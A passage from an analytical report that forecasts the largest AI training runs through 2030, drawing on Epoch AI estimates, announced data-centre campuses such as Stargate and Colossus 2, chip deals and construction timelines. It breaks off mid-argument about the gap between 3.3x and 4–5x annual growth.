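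The 2024 projection started from Llama and assumed growth of about 4.1x a year, so the largest runs have been ahead of it since early 2025, though their lead has been shrinking. At release, Grok 3 was about five times the projected size, Grok 4 and Mythos about three times, and Astra about twice. If Astra is still the largest run in December 2026, it will be about 40% above the projection.

Measuring growth over a longer period reduces the influence of any one model. From GPT-3 in mid-2020, at 3e23 FLOP, record training compute grew by an average of 4.8x a year up to Grok 3, 4.3x up to Grok 4 and slightly under 4x up to Astra. The slowdown is clearer from Grok 3 to Astra alone, when compute grew only about 2.2x a year. But this depends heavily on the estimate for Astra. If Astra used three times as much compute as estimated, growth since Grok 3 was 4.4x a year and there was no slowdown.

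Nesov's figures show a similar pattern. They rise from 2.1e25 FLOP for 2023 models to 2e26, 6e26 and then 1.3e27 for 2026 models, an average of 4x a year. Growth slows from almost 10x in the first step to 3x and then about 2x. Part of the first step comes from a switch to 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips used for GPT-4 did not support and which Nesov assumes for every later model. With 16-bit arithmetic throughout, the average would be about 3.1x a year.

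### Epoch AI's figure of 5x a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page updated on 5 November 2026, still gives growth of 5x a year since 2020 for frontier language models. This figure and the one showing slower growth since Grok 3 measure different things, so both can be correct.

Epoch AI fits its trend to models that were among the five largest when they were released. This trend can keep rising even when no model sets a new record, because the second- to fifth-largest models may be catching up. The fit also gives equal weight to the well-documented years before 2024, so a few slow quarters at the end barely change the slope.

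Data for those last quarters are sparse. Epoch AI notes in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The *Trends in AI* page suggests the same. It puts total growth since 2020 at roughly 10,000x, which takes about 5.7 years at 5x a year. Counting from the start of 2020, the trend would have reached 10,000x in autumn 2025 and about 60,000x by November 2026, the date of the page. Although 10,000x is a rounded figure, it fits a trend line that stops in 2025 better than one that continues to November 2026.

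The 5x figure is therefore good evidence about growth from 2020 to early 2025 but weak evidence about 2026. Company-wide computing capacity can partly substitute for the missing data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or about 4x a year. OpenAI's largest training run would have grown just as fast if it had used a constant share of that capacity, but companies can change the share from one model to the next. GPT-5, for example, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 even though OpenAI's capacity was growing.

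### Runs that nobody has reported

Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest known training run, meaning the largest estimate in its database. The claim may also be out of date, because it comes from an undated summary that lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known data centre, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026, *Trends in AI* listed Colossus 2 as the largest, at 1.5 million.

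The database could be missing a larger run for several reasons. The developer may have released the model without enough information to estimate its compute, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may also have finished training the model but not released it yet, or abandoned the run. Epoch AI acknowledges that its data lag behind training and omit models that developers never reveal, but adds that the largest models of any period usually do become public. That is probably true, but a public model's training compute may still be unknown. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are both public, and either could have used more compute than Astra.

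Known data centres limit how large an unreported run could be. Lee expected Colossus 2 to have more than twice the capacity of Microsoft's Atlanta site by the end of 2026. That capacity would allow a single three-month run of about 3e27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 6e27 in 8-bit. An unreported run of 5e27 is possible, but it would need most of the largest known site for three months, or several sites combined. xAI could not use all of Colossus 2, because SpaceX was renting part of it to Anthropic.

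Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in 2025 that he did not expect a pretraining run of 1e27 until 2027. He estimated that such a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs for three months, nearly half of the around 500,000 he estimated OpenAI had at the start of 2025. If Nesov is right about Mythos, a run of this size happened about a year earlier than You expected. Astra probably passed 1e27 too, if OpenAI trained it mostly in 8-bit, but its total includes post-training, so it may not contradict a forecast about pretraining alone.

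Epoch AI was more accurate in predicting that OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI describes Astra as its largest run, which confirms the prediction.

### The largest models and the best ones

The models with the largest training runs in 2025 were not clearly the best. According to Transformer, Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the publication that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result because better algorithms are harder to get than money. You believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. In November 2026, Musk conceded that xAI's Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

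Mythos's capabilities attracted great attention in April 2026, but they are weak evidence for a run of 1.3e27 FLOP. A disappointing model can still set a compute record, and a forecast of the largest run in 2030 should count that model's training run.

### The growth still needed to reach 2e29

Grok 4's training run was 400 times smaller than 2e29 FLOP, with 5.5 years left until the end of 2030. Reaching 2e29 FLOP by then required the compute of the largest run to grow by a factor of 400^(1/5.5), or about 3x, each year.

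| Starting point | Compute (FLOP) | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B at release, July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 3.8x |
| Grok 4 at release, July 2025 | 5e26 | 3.0x |
| Mythos at release, April 2026 | 1.3e27 | 2.9x |
| GPT-6 Astra at release, September 2026 | 1.6e27 | 3.1x |
| Astra still the record in December 2026 | 1.6e27 | 3.3x |
| Grok 4 still the record in December 2026 | 5e26 | 4.4x |

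If any of the compute estimates inferred for 2026 runs is about right, developers can reach 2e29 FLOP by 2030 with slower growth than in 2020–2025. If no run has used more compute than Grok 4, developers will need to return to the 2020–2025 growth rate and sustain it for four years. The second case is unlikely, because Astra's training run would have exceeded 5e26 FLOP even in 16-bit arithmetic unless it was short or inefficient.

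Errors in the estimates matter less here than in the comparison with the growth path, because they are spread over more years. If the figure for Astra is too high or too low by a factor of three, the growth needed from its release is between 2.4x and 3.9x a year.

The required growth of 3x a year is still faster than the roughly 2.2x a year between Grok 3 and Astra. At that slower pace, the largest run at the end of 2030 would be about 5e28 FLOP, a quarter of the 2024 projection. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after Astra. Using all of them for three months under the same assumptions would give about 6e27 FLOP. If the record is still 1.6e27 FLOP at the end of 2027, reaching 2e29 by the end of 2030 would require 5x growth a year.

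## How much weight to give announced campuses and chip deals

A run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 GW under the 2024 projection's assumptions, and AI companies have announced far more power than that. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Epoch AI puts the running capacity of 96 of the largest sites, probably a similar set, at only 19.6 GW, including cooling and other overhead. A forecaster has to judge how much of the remaining projected capacity will be built by 2030.

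### The ladder of evidence

The table orders the evidence for a project from weakest to strongest, with an example of each kind from OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Evidence | Example | What it was worth by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Stargate's goal of 10 GW, January 2025 | Sites for up to 9.6 GW, of which about 1.2 GW runs |
| Letter of intent | Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI | A smaller investment on different terms |
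| Binding contract | Anthropic's contracts for 15 GW | 5.9–9.6 GW at identified sites |
| Financing | Oracle's contract to build for OpenAI | Fully funded, according to Oracle |
| Permits and power supply | Stargate's New Mexico campus | Under construction, but its gas pipeline is six months late |
| Visible construction | Abilene, April 2026 | Half as much capacity running as the buildings suggested |
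| Chips running | Abilene, November 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents |

A binding contract is better evidence of how much computing capacity a company wants than of when that capacity will arrive. Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the filing for its stock market listing. But the money is due only as the suppliers deliver, so Anthropic will pay later if they build late (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

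Companies also often sign contracts before anyone has chosen a site. Anthropic had contracted 15 GW by October 2026, but Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of the emissions from the company's power use, could match only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of that to specific sites. Some of the rest may have undisclosed sites.

Financing removes one common reason for failure. On 20 November 2026, Oracle said it had all the money it needed to fulfil its OpenAI contract, after raising about $20 billion that month from shares and bonds (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026). But money alone is not enough to finish a gas pipeline, and projects do not always reach milestones in the usual order. The New Mexico campus had a tenant, funding and foundations before it had a secure gas supply.

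Gigawatts are a better unit than dollars for comparing announcements, because the dollar figures cover different things. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre with its chips costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Stargate's original goal works out at $50 billion per gigawatt, and Oracle's contract with OpenAI, worth more than $300 billion over five years for 4.5 GW, works out at about $67 billion per gigawatt. An estimate of gigawatts from a dollar headline can therefore easily be off by a factor of two.

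### Stargate since January 2025

Stargate is a data centre programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. It was formally announced in January 2025 and aims to build 10 GW for $500 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 GW. In September the partners named five more sites, which brought the plans to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years, Fortune (2025) reported. Converge Digest reported that the partners expected to reach the full $500 billion in commitments by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule.

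Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found signs of development at all seven US sites in April 2026. The table combines its figures for total site power with later news.

| Site | Planned capacity (GW) | Projected completion | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q4 2026 | Running at about its full planned computing capacity (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q4 2028 | First roof going on (April), fully permitted (November) |
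| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2028 | Under construction, gas supply delayed (October) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q4 2028 | First building framed (March) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q4 2028 | Foundation work (February) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2028 | Foundation work, local opposition (March–April) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 | Unknown | Some land cleared, local ban on future data centres (February–April) |

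Abilene is the only one of the seven known to be running, and the January 2025 announcement had little to do with it, because construction there began in the second quarter of 2024. In September 2025 Oracle said the campus was already in use. Epoch AI first estimated that 0.6 GW was operating in mid-April 2026, because four of the eight buildings looked finished. Within a week it cut the figure to 0.3 GW, since a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of computing equipment was on. It also moved the projected completion from the third quarter of 2026 to the fourth.

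Epoch AI puts the site at 824 MW of IT power and just over 1 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, the full computing capacity it had projected. Oracle says construction is nearly complete. Each of the eight buildings can hold 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, so the campus has room for about 400,000, up to four times as many as OpenAI used to train Astra.

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but by April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Abilene's builder, Crusoe, on the adjacent 900 MW site. The land and power will probably still serve AI, so the change matters more for forecasts of OpenAI's computing capacity than for forecasts of the world's AI capacity.

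The New Mexico campus, known as Project Jupiter, has had the most trouble. Oracle is its main tenant, and the latest design calls for 2.45 GW from fuel cells that run on natural gas. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) reports that state regulators twice refused the pipeline and that its completion date slipped from August 2026 to February 2027. Oracle was considering trucking in gas at about four times the price.

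In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause excusing a party from its obligations because of events outside its control. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that the notice would let Oracle delay payments if the campus missed its 2028 target, and that Oracle was not trying to leave the deal. Oracle says the project is on schedule, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected that the campus would have 5.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. A six-month delay to a pipeline need not delay a campus due two years later, especially if Oracle is willing to pay for trucks.

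The September 2025 timetable looks more accurate for Stargate's total capacity than for individual sites. Epoch AI projects that Stargate will pass 7 GW in late 2028, only a few months later than the partners said. OpenAI had said that the Milam County and Lordstown sites could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI now expects Milam County to be finished at the end of 2028.

OpenAI has also signed a lease for a much larger campus in Ohio, separate from Lordstown. According to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), the lease runs for 20 years, the first 800 MW should start in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032. The 10 GW in the headline refers to new energy infrastructure supporting the site, so the computing equipment will probably draw less. Taking 10 GW as the campus's capacity in 2028 would overestimate it by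 a factor of 12.

### How Epoch AI tracks construction

Companies seldom publish how much of a site is running, so Epoch AI estimates it from outside evidence. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts find sites through news, company statements and satellite images, then look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Local permits often list the generators and sometimes the planned buildings.

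Cooling equipment gives a measure of power because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the units and estimates the capacity of each from features such as the number and size of its fans:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for large cloud companies, or 1.4 for other operators, to get the peak power of the whole site. It then works out the computing capacity from the chips the owner was probably installing at the time.

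It estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene, it settled on 147 MW per building after finding six sources with figures from 139 to 190 MW. The method can fail if analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for the building's size. Standard Amazon buildings are even harder to estimate because they have no obvious cooling units outside.

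Images also show buildings and cooling sooner than they show working chips, which led Epoch AI to overestimate Abilene in April. They rarely show who uses the chips, and cloud companies often keep secret how they divide a site among customers, so a good estimate of a campus does not guarantee a good estimate of one company's fleet.

Epoch AI's database covers a fast-growing share of the world's AI compute. It covered about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide in November 2025, as 404 Media reported, and about 27% of deployed compute in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). The share reached 44% in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% on 3 December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The rise of 17 percentage points between July and September came mainly from finding more sites, so growth in the database's total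 is a poor measure of how fast companies are building.

The database is also a poor guide to total capacity in 2030. It includes a planned site only if construction has begun and the site has a good chance of completion, which in practice limits it to the next two or three years. Many campuses that will run in 2030 had not started construction by late 2026.

Republished figures can introduce new errors. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a map based on Epoch AI's data, lists Abilene with 824 MW now and 1,154 MW planned. The first number appears to be IT power and the second the power of the whole site, since 1,154 is 1.4 times 824. Readers could therefore mistake the 330 MW difference for capacity still to be built.

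### Contested and cancelled projects

The same map shows 76 operating sites, 20 under construction and 8 projects that are contested, blocked or cancelled. Dividing 8 by the total of 104 does not give a failure rate, because the map's editors compiled the last group by hand from a separate search, and Epoch AI's list leaves out projects that never start construction. Failures are probably more common among projects at the earliest stages, which neither list covers well.

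The developer Stream plans a 500 MW data centre in New York, near land belonging to the Tonawanda Seneca. The tribe and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, are fighting it in court. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reports that the state had not decided whether the governor's July 2026 order on very large data centres applied to the project.

Opposition could slow later projects more than those already under way. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Texas has introduced a moratorium on data centre approvals, but Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* predicts little effect on the nearly $90 billion of projects under construction there. With the moratorium in place, the Shackelford County campus, which has all its permits, is more likely to be built than an equally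 large Texas site that still needs them.

A paused construction project may still go ahead. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025. By November 2026, Epoch AI projected that the campus would reach 2.7 GW by May 2028, more than any of the seven Stargate sites.

### The chip deals

OpenAI and Anthropic have also announced deals for the chips themselves, in quantities that would use gigawatts of power.

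| Deal | Announced size | First capacity due | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Nvidia, September 2025 | 10 GW | 1 GW in the second half of 2026 | Letter of intent |
| OpenAI and AMD, October 2025 | 6 GW | 1 GW in the second half of 2026 | Supply agreement |
| OpenAI and Broadcom, October 2025 | 10 GW | Second half of 2026 | Term sheet for deployment |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom, April 2026 | About 3.5 GW | From 2027 | Signed agreement |
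| Anthropic and Amazon, April 2026 | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | Signed agreement |

Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed the 10 GW (The Pulse by 42neurons, *OpenAI's announced datacenter locations*). In February 2026 it instead agreed to invest $30 billion as part of a wider funding round. Nvidia is still closely involved in OpenAI's expansion. For example, it is backing the first 4.25 GW of the new Ohio campus with its own credit and has bought a $1.5 billion stake in the developer.

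AMD's agreement lets OpenAI acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages, as OpenAI deploys chips and AMD's share price meets targets. Broadcom's deal is for chips that OpenAI designs, and deployment is due to finish by the end of 2029. Epoch AI's November 2026 summary of chips in major data centres listed only chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. This is weak evidence that the AMD and Broadcom deliveries were still small, because the summary leaves out some recent chips. Oracle expected to hand over racks of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips within weeks.

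Anthropic's deal with Amazon is the furthest along. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years and said it already used over a million Trainium 2 chips. By November 2026, the Amazon campus that Anthropic uses in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 MW of IT power, the most of any site Epoch AI tracks. Amazon has probably delivered the promised first gigawatt, if most of it is at that campus. It may supply up to 4 GW more.

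Anthropic (2026) promised only "multiple gigawatts" of Google's TPU chips from 2027 under its agreement with Google and Broadcom. The figure of about 3.5 GW, for 2027 to 2031, comes from a table of Anthropic's deals published by the investment site inter.capital. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If Anthropic's sales disappoint, it could lose funding just when it has trouble paying for chips.

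Anthropic's filing is a better guide to timing than the announcements. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports commitments of $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. About three-quarters of the money is therefore for capacity due to start within about a year, although some of those contracts run for up to 20 years.

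An amendment on 10 November put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $451.6 billion of this falls before the end of 2030. Roughly half of this total, the largest headline figure, is therefore for years after the 2030 forecast date.

### Counting the same gigawatts twice

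A data centre needs a building, power, chips and a customer, and different companies may announce each of them, so the same capacity can be counted more than once. Oracle fulfils its 4.5 GW contract with OpenAI by building Stargate campuses, so those 4.5 GW are already part of Stargate's 10 GW. Oracle then fills the campuses with Nvidia chips, which could also count towards the 10 GW in Nvidia's letter of intent. One gigawatt at Shackelford County could therefore appear in all three totals.

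The same Anthropic TPUs can show up as a chip order, a loan, a lease and four building projects. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a company set up to buy the chips with about $36 billion of debt and lease them to Anthropic, reportedly for data centres in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found parts of this arrangement in the filings of four other companies.

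Financial totals overlap in the same way. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The $900.9 billion probably already includes most of that sum and most of the $276.2 billion owed to three cloud companies, so adding the three figures would overstate the total by up to two-thirds.

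Rented sites can also be counted twice. Colossus 2 appears in SpaceX's capacity because SpaceX owns it, and in Anthropic's because Anthropic is a tenant. A change of tenant can cause the same error. For example, a list that still credits OpenAI with 2.1 GW at Abilene and also credits Microsoft with the adjacent site counts 900 MW twice.

The simplest remedy is to count buildings and assign each one to the company that will use it. Chip deals are then a check on whether there will be enough hardware to fill the buildings. This method can miss capacity without a publicly known site, such as part of Anthropic's 15 GW, so it gives a low estimate for years well ahead.

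### Real intent or bargaining

Some observers read the announcements mainly as a way to raise money and win over doubters. Fortune described the September 2025 event in Abilene as a media spectacle staged to counter critics. A company can easily announce a large round number prefaced by "up to", and doing so can help it get better terms from suppliers or a higher valuation from investors. Several suppliers also invest in their customers. Amazon, for example, has offered to invest up to $20 billion more in Anthropic if Anthropic meets commercial milestones. An announcement by two companies with a stake in each other's success is weaker evidence than one by a buyer and an independent seller.

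One reason to think the companies intend to follow through is that they would lose money by walking away. Anthropic owes its minimum payments even if demand falls, while its customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) presents this mismatch as a threat to its margins. A company that wanted only publicity would avoid such terms. OpenAI and Anthropic also want capacity sooner than the big campuses can provide it. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September 2026 that both were looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW while gigawatt projects lagged.

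The two readings are compatible. Developers borrow against a tenant's promise to pay, so announcing a lease is part of getting the campus built. In the Ohio deal, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover the developer's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant takes over, including up to $105 billion if the developer has to sell the site for less than its value. The developer evidently wanted more security than OpenAI's promise to pay, and Nvidia was confident enough in the demand to provide it.

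By late 2026 the evidence suggested that the announced campuses and chip deals were serious plans with optimistic dates. Stargate's partners had found sites for nearly all of the 10 GW they announced and had begun work at those sites. Most of the capacity that remains uncertain depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep paying for it.

### Reducing 50 GW to about 11

OpenAI's three chip deals, Stargate's goal, the Oracle contract and the new Ohio campus add up to 50.5 GW, but a headline total like this can shrink considerably.

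| Step | Remaining total (GW) |
|---|---|
| Add every headline figure | 50.5 |
| Remove the 26 GW of chip deals, since the chips go into data centres | 24.5 |
| Remove Oracle's 4.5 GW, which is part of Stargate | 20.0 |
| Replace Stargate's 10 GW goal with the plans for its seven sites | 19.6 |
| Count only the part of the Ohio campus likely to be due by the end of 2030 | 15.0 |
| Weight each site by the strength of the evidence | 11.4 |

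The Ohio figure of 5.4 GW at the end of 2030 is based on steady growth from 0.8 GW at the end of 2028 to 10 GW at the end of 2032. It is generous because it counts all 10 GW of energy infrastructure as campus capacity.

The last step multiplies each site's capacity by a rough probability that it will be running by the end of 2030. The probabilities are judgements, because too few gigawatt projects have finished to calculate a success rate.

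| Site | Capacity (GW) | Weight | Expected capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1.2 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Shackelford County | 2.0 | 90% | 1.8 |
| New Mexico | 2.2 | 80% | 1.8 |
| Milam County, Port Washington and Saline Township | 3.9 | 85% | 3.3 |
| Lordstown | 0.3 | 30% | 0.1 |
| New Ohio campus | 5.4 | 60% | 3.2 |

Most of the weights are high because the sites are due in 2028 and could be two years late and still count toward 2030. The weights should be much lower for a forecast of capacity at the end of 2028. The total would be 15 GW if everything went to plan, but 7.9 GW if the New Mexico and Lordstown sites failed and the Ohio campus delivered only its first 800 MW.

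The result forecasts only part of OpenAI's fleet, because the company also rents from Microsoft, Amazon and others. Epoch AI reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Most Stargate sites will still be under construction then, so OpenAI will need rented capacity to reach that figure.

Even so, 11 GW is more than the roughly 8 GW that the best-supplied developer was projected in 2024 to have for training across several sites. Power therefore looks less likely to rule out a run of 2e29 FLOP than it did in 2024, provided OpenAI can connect its sites or the Ohio campus grows on schedule. No other site in the example exceeds 2.5 GW, so a 6 GW run in 2030 would have to span several campuses, and OpenAI would have to divert much of that capacity from serving users.

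## How fast large sites get built

Under the 2024 projection's assumptions, a run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 5 GW of IT power. The largest known AI site had 1.2 GW in late November 2026. Whether a site four times that size can be running by 2030 depends on how long construction takes and whether bigger sites take longer. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has built the fastest so far, at two data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee.

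### Colossus in 122 days

xAI switched on its Colossus cluster of 100,000 H100s at the start of September 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, reported Elon Musk's statement that the work took 122 days from start to finish. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre of this size usually takes one to two years.

xAI avoided several of the usual delays. It moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory instead of putting up a new building. It took chips that had already arrived at Tesla, another of Musk's companies, at a time when Microsoft, Google and Amazon were competing for the same model. City officials approved the project very quickly. xAI also brought in gas turbines on trucks, which let it bypass the grid and the usual permitting, according to Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

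Musk promised to double the cluster within a few months. Epoch AI estimates that it reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-February 2025, so the second 100,000 took about five and a half months, longer than the first. xAI later added about 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which brought the site to roughly 300 MW, according to the technology site OODA Loop.

### Repeating it at a gigawatt

xAI began clearing land for a second Memphis site in February 2025. The table shows its progress as estimated in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, with a later figure for November 2026.

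| Date | Stage | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | First 110,000 GPUs running | 239 | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | Another 110,000 GPUs | 490 | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | Another 220,000 GPUs | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | Largest known AI site | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | 1,531 | 1,824,000 |

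The gas turbines worked at this scale too. xAI put them just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, and by June 2026 they could supply around 900 MW. Other developers are copying the approach. Better Data Center Project counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity that would serve data centres directly. If many of these plans go ahead, developers may avoid waiting for a grid connection but have to wait for turbines or pipelines instead, as happened at OpenAI's New Mexico campus. The approach also limits where they can build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that companies favour states such as Texas, which have plentiful gas and lighter regulation.

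Reusing a building helped xAI only at the start of Colossus 2, which began beside an existing building but needed new ones to keep growing. Borrowing chips doesn't work at this scale either, because no sister company had 440,000 spare GPUs, the number Colossus 2 was using by June 2026. Colossus 2's first phase took 233 days, nearly twice as long as the original Colossus, though it had 2.8 times the computing capacity.

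Individual buildings still go up about as fast as in 2024. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX finished one new building at Colossus 2 in about five months, and they expect another, called Gun Range, to take about four. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that Musk announced Gun Range and a second new building, both in Southaven, Mississippi, for the end of the year. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts working 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior and install the chips.

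Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that labour could become the most acute shortage. SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of homes near Colossus 2, partly to house construction workers and partly to settle complaints about noise.

### One site, several users

xAI built the original Colossus to train Grok 3. By 2026, Epoch AI listed its only user as Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic has also rented part of Colossus 2 since June 2026, sharing it with SpaceX and Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers.

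The capacity of the largest site is only a rough guide to the size of the largest run. A company can connect several campuses and train one model across them, so a run can be larger than any one site would allow. Epoch AI says this is uncommon and developers have so far demonstrated it only below the scale of the largest runs.

### How long a gigawatt takes

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build. It counts from the first visible land clearing to the date when total site power, including cooling, reaches 1 GW. Satellite images and permits arrive irregularly, so either date can be wrong by months.

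When Epoch AI (2025) first reported that such sites could take two years or less to build, no site in its database had reached 1 GW. The largest had about 400 MW of IT power, so the finding relied on projected dates. It can now be checked against two sites. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of total power by June 2026, 15.5 months after land clearing began. OpenAI's Abilene campus passed 1 GW around the start of November 2026, 28 to 31 months after construction started. The average is a little under two years, but Abilene took almost twice as long as Colossus 2.

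Epoch AI's projections for individual sites are less reliable than the sum of those projections. The table compares Epoch AI's June 2026 projections for late November with its later estimates.

| Site | Projected in June (H100-equivalents) | Estimated in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1.48 million |
| Abilene | 1.0 million | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 0.82 million | 0.82 million |
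| Prometheus (Meta) | 1.0 million | 0.77 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 0.74 million | 0.77 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 million | Below 0.77 million |

The combined capacity of the first five sites came within 5% of the projection, because Colossus 2 made up for the delay at Prometheus. New Carlisle reached its projected size in October, four months late.

### The record for a single site

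Epoch AI tracks which site has the most computing capacity at any time, and found that this record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. The estimate uses only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied their dates and sizes within the likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. In late November 2026 the trend implied a record of about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, close to the actual size of Colossus 2.

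The record for IT power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. It has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3x a year, according to Epoch AI. From the original Colossus in September 2024 to Colossus 2 in November 2026, computing capacity per megawatt grew about 1.25x a year, close to the 1.28x assumed in the 2024 projection.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected that no site would have clearly more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The next candidate was a Google site called Goodnight, which Epoch projected would reach 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a rival that could open much earlier would probably have been visible in satellite images already. Colossus 2 itself could still expand in the meantime, and it has already grown by a third since June.

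Epoch AI expected the record to return to its trend around the start of 2028, when two larger sites, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, were due. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It still projects that Hyperion will reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is about 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in November 2026 but 30% below the trend.

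Hyperion's projected IT power is 1.6 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. To reach the projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents, its chips would have to do nearly twice as much computing per watt as those at Colossus 2. If Meta had to fill the campus with older chips, it could open on time and still fall well short of that projection.

Growth in the power record may be slowing. The three sites Epoch AI expects to set records in the first half of 2028 have about half the power the trend implies. Epoch AI also fitted a separate line to the projected sites and found growth of 1.5x a year. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, because there are only five projected sites and their construction schedules could change.

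### The gap between 3.3x and 4–5x

If the largest run always used the same share of the largest site for the same length of time, training compute would grow 3.3x a year, more slowly than the 4–5x path. Over four years the shortfall would add up to a factor of 2 to 5. Faster chips can't make up the difference, because the count of H100-equivalents already includes them. Four other changes could:

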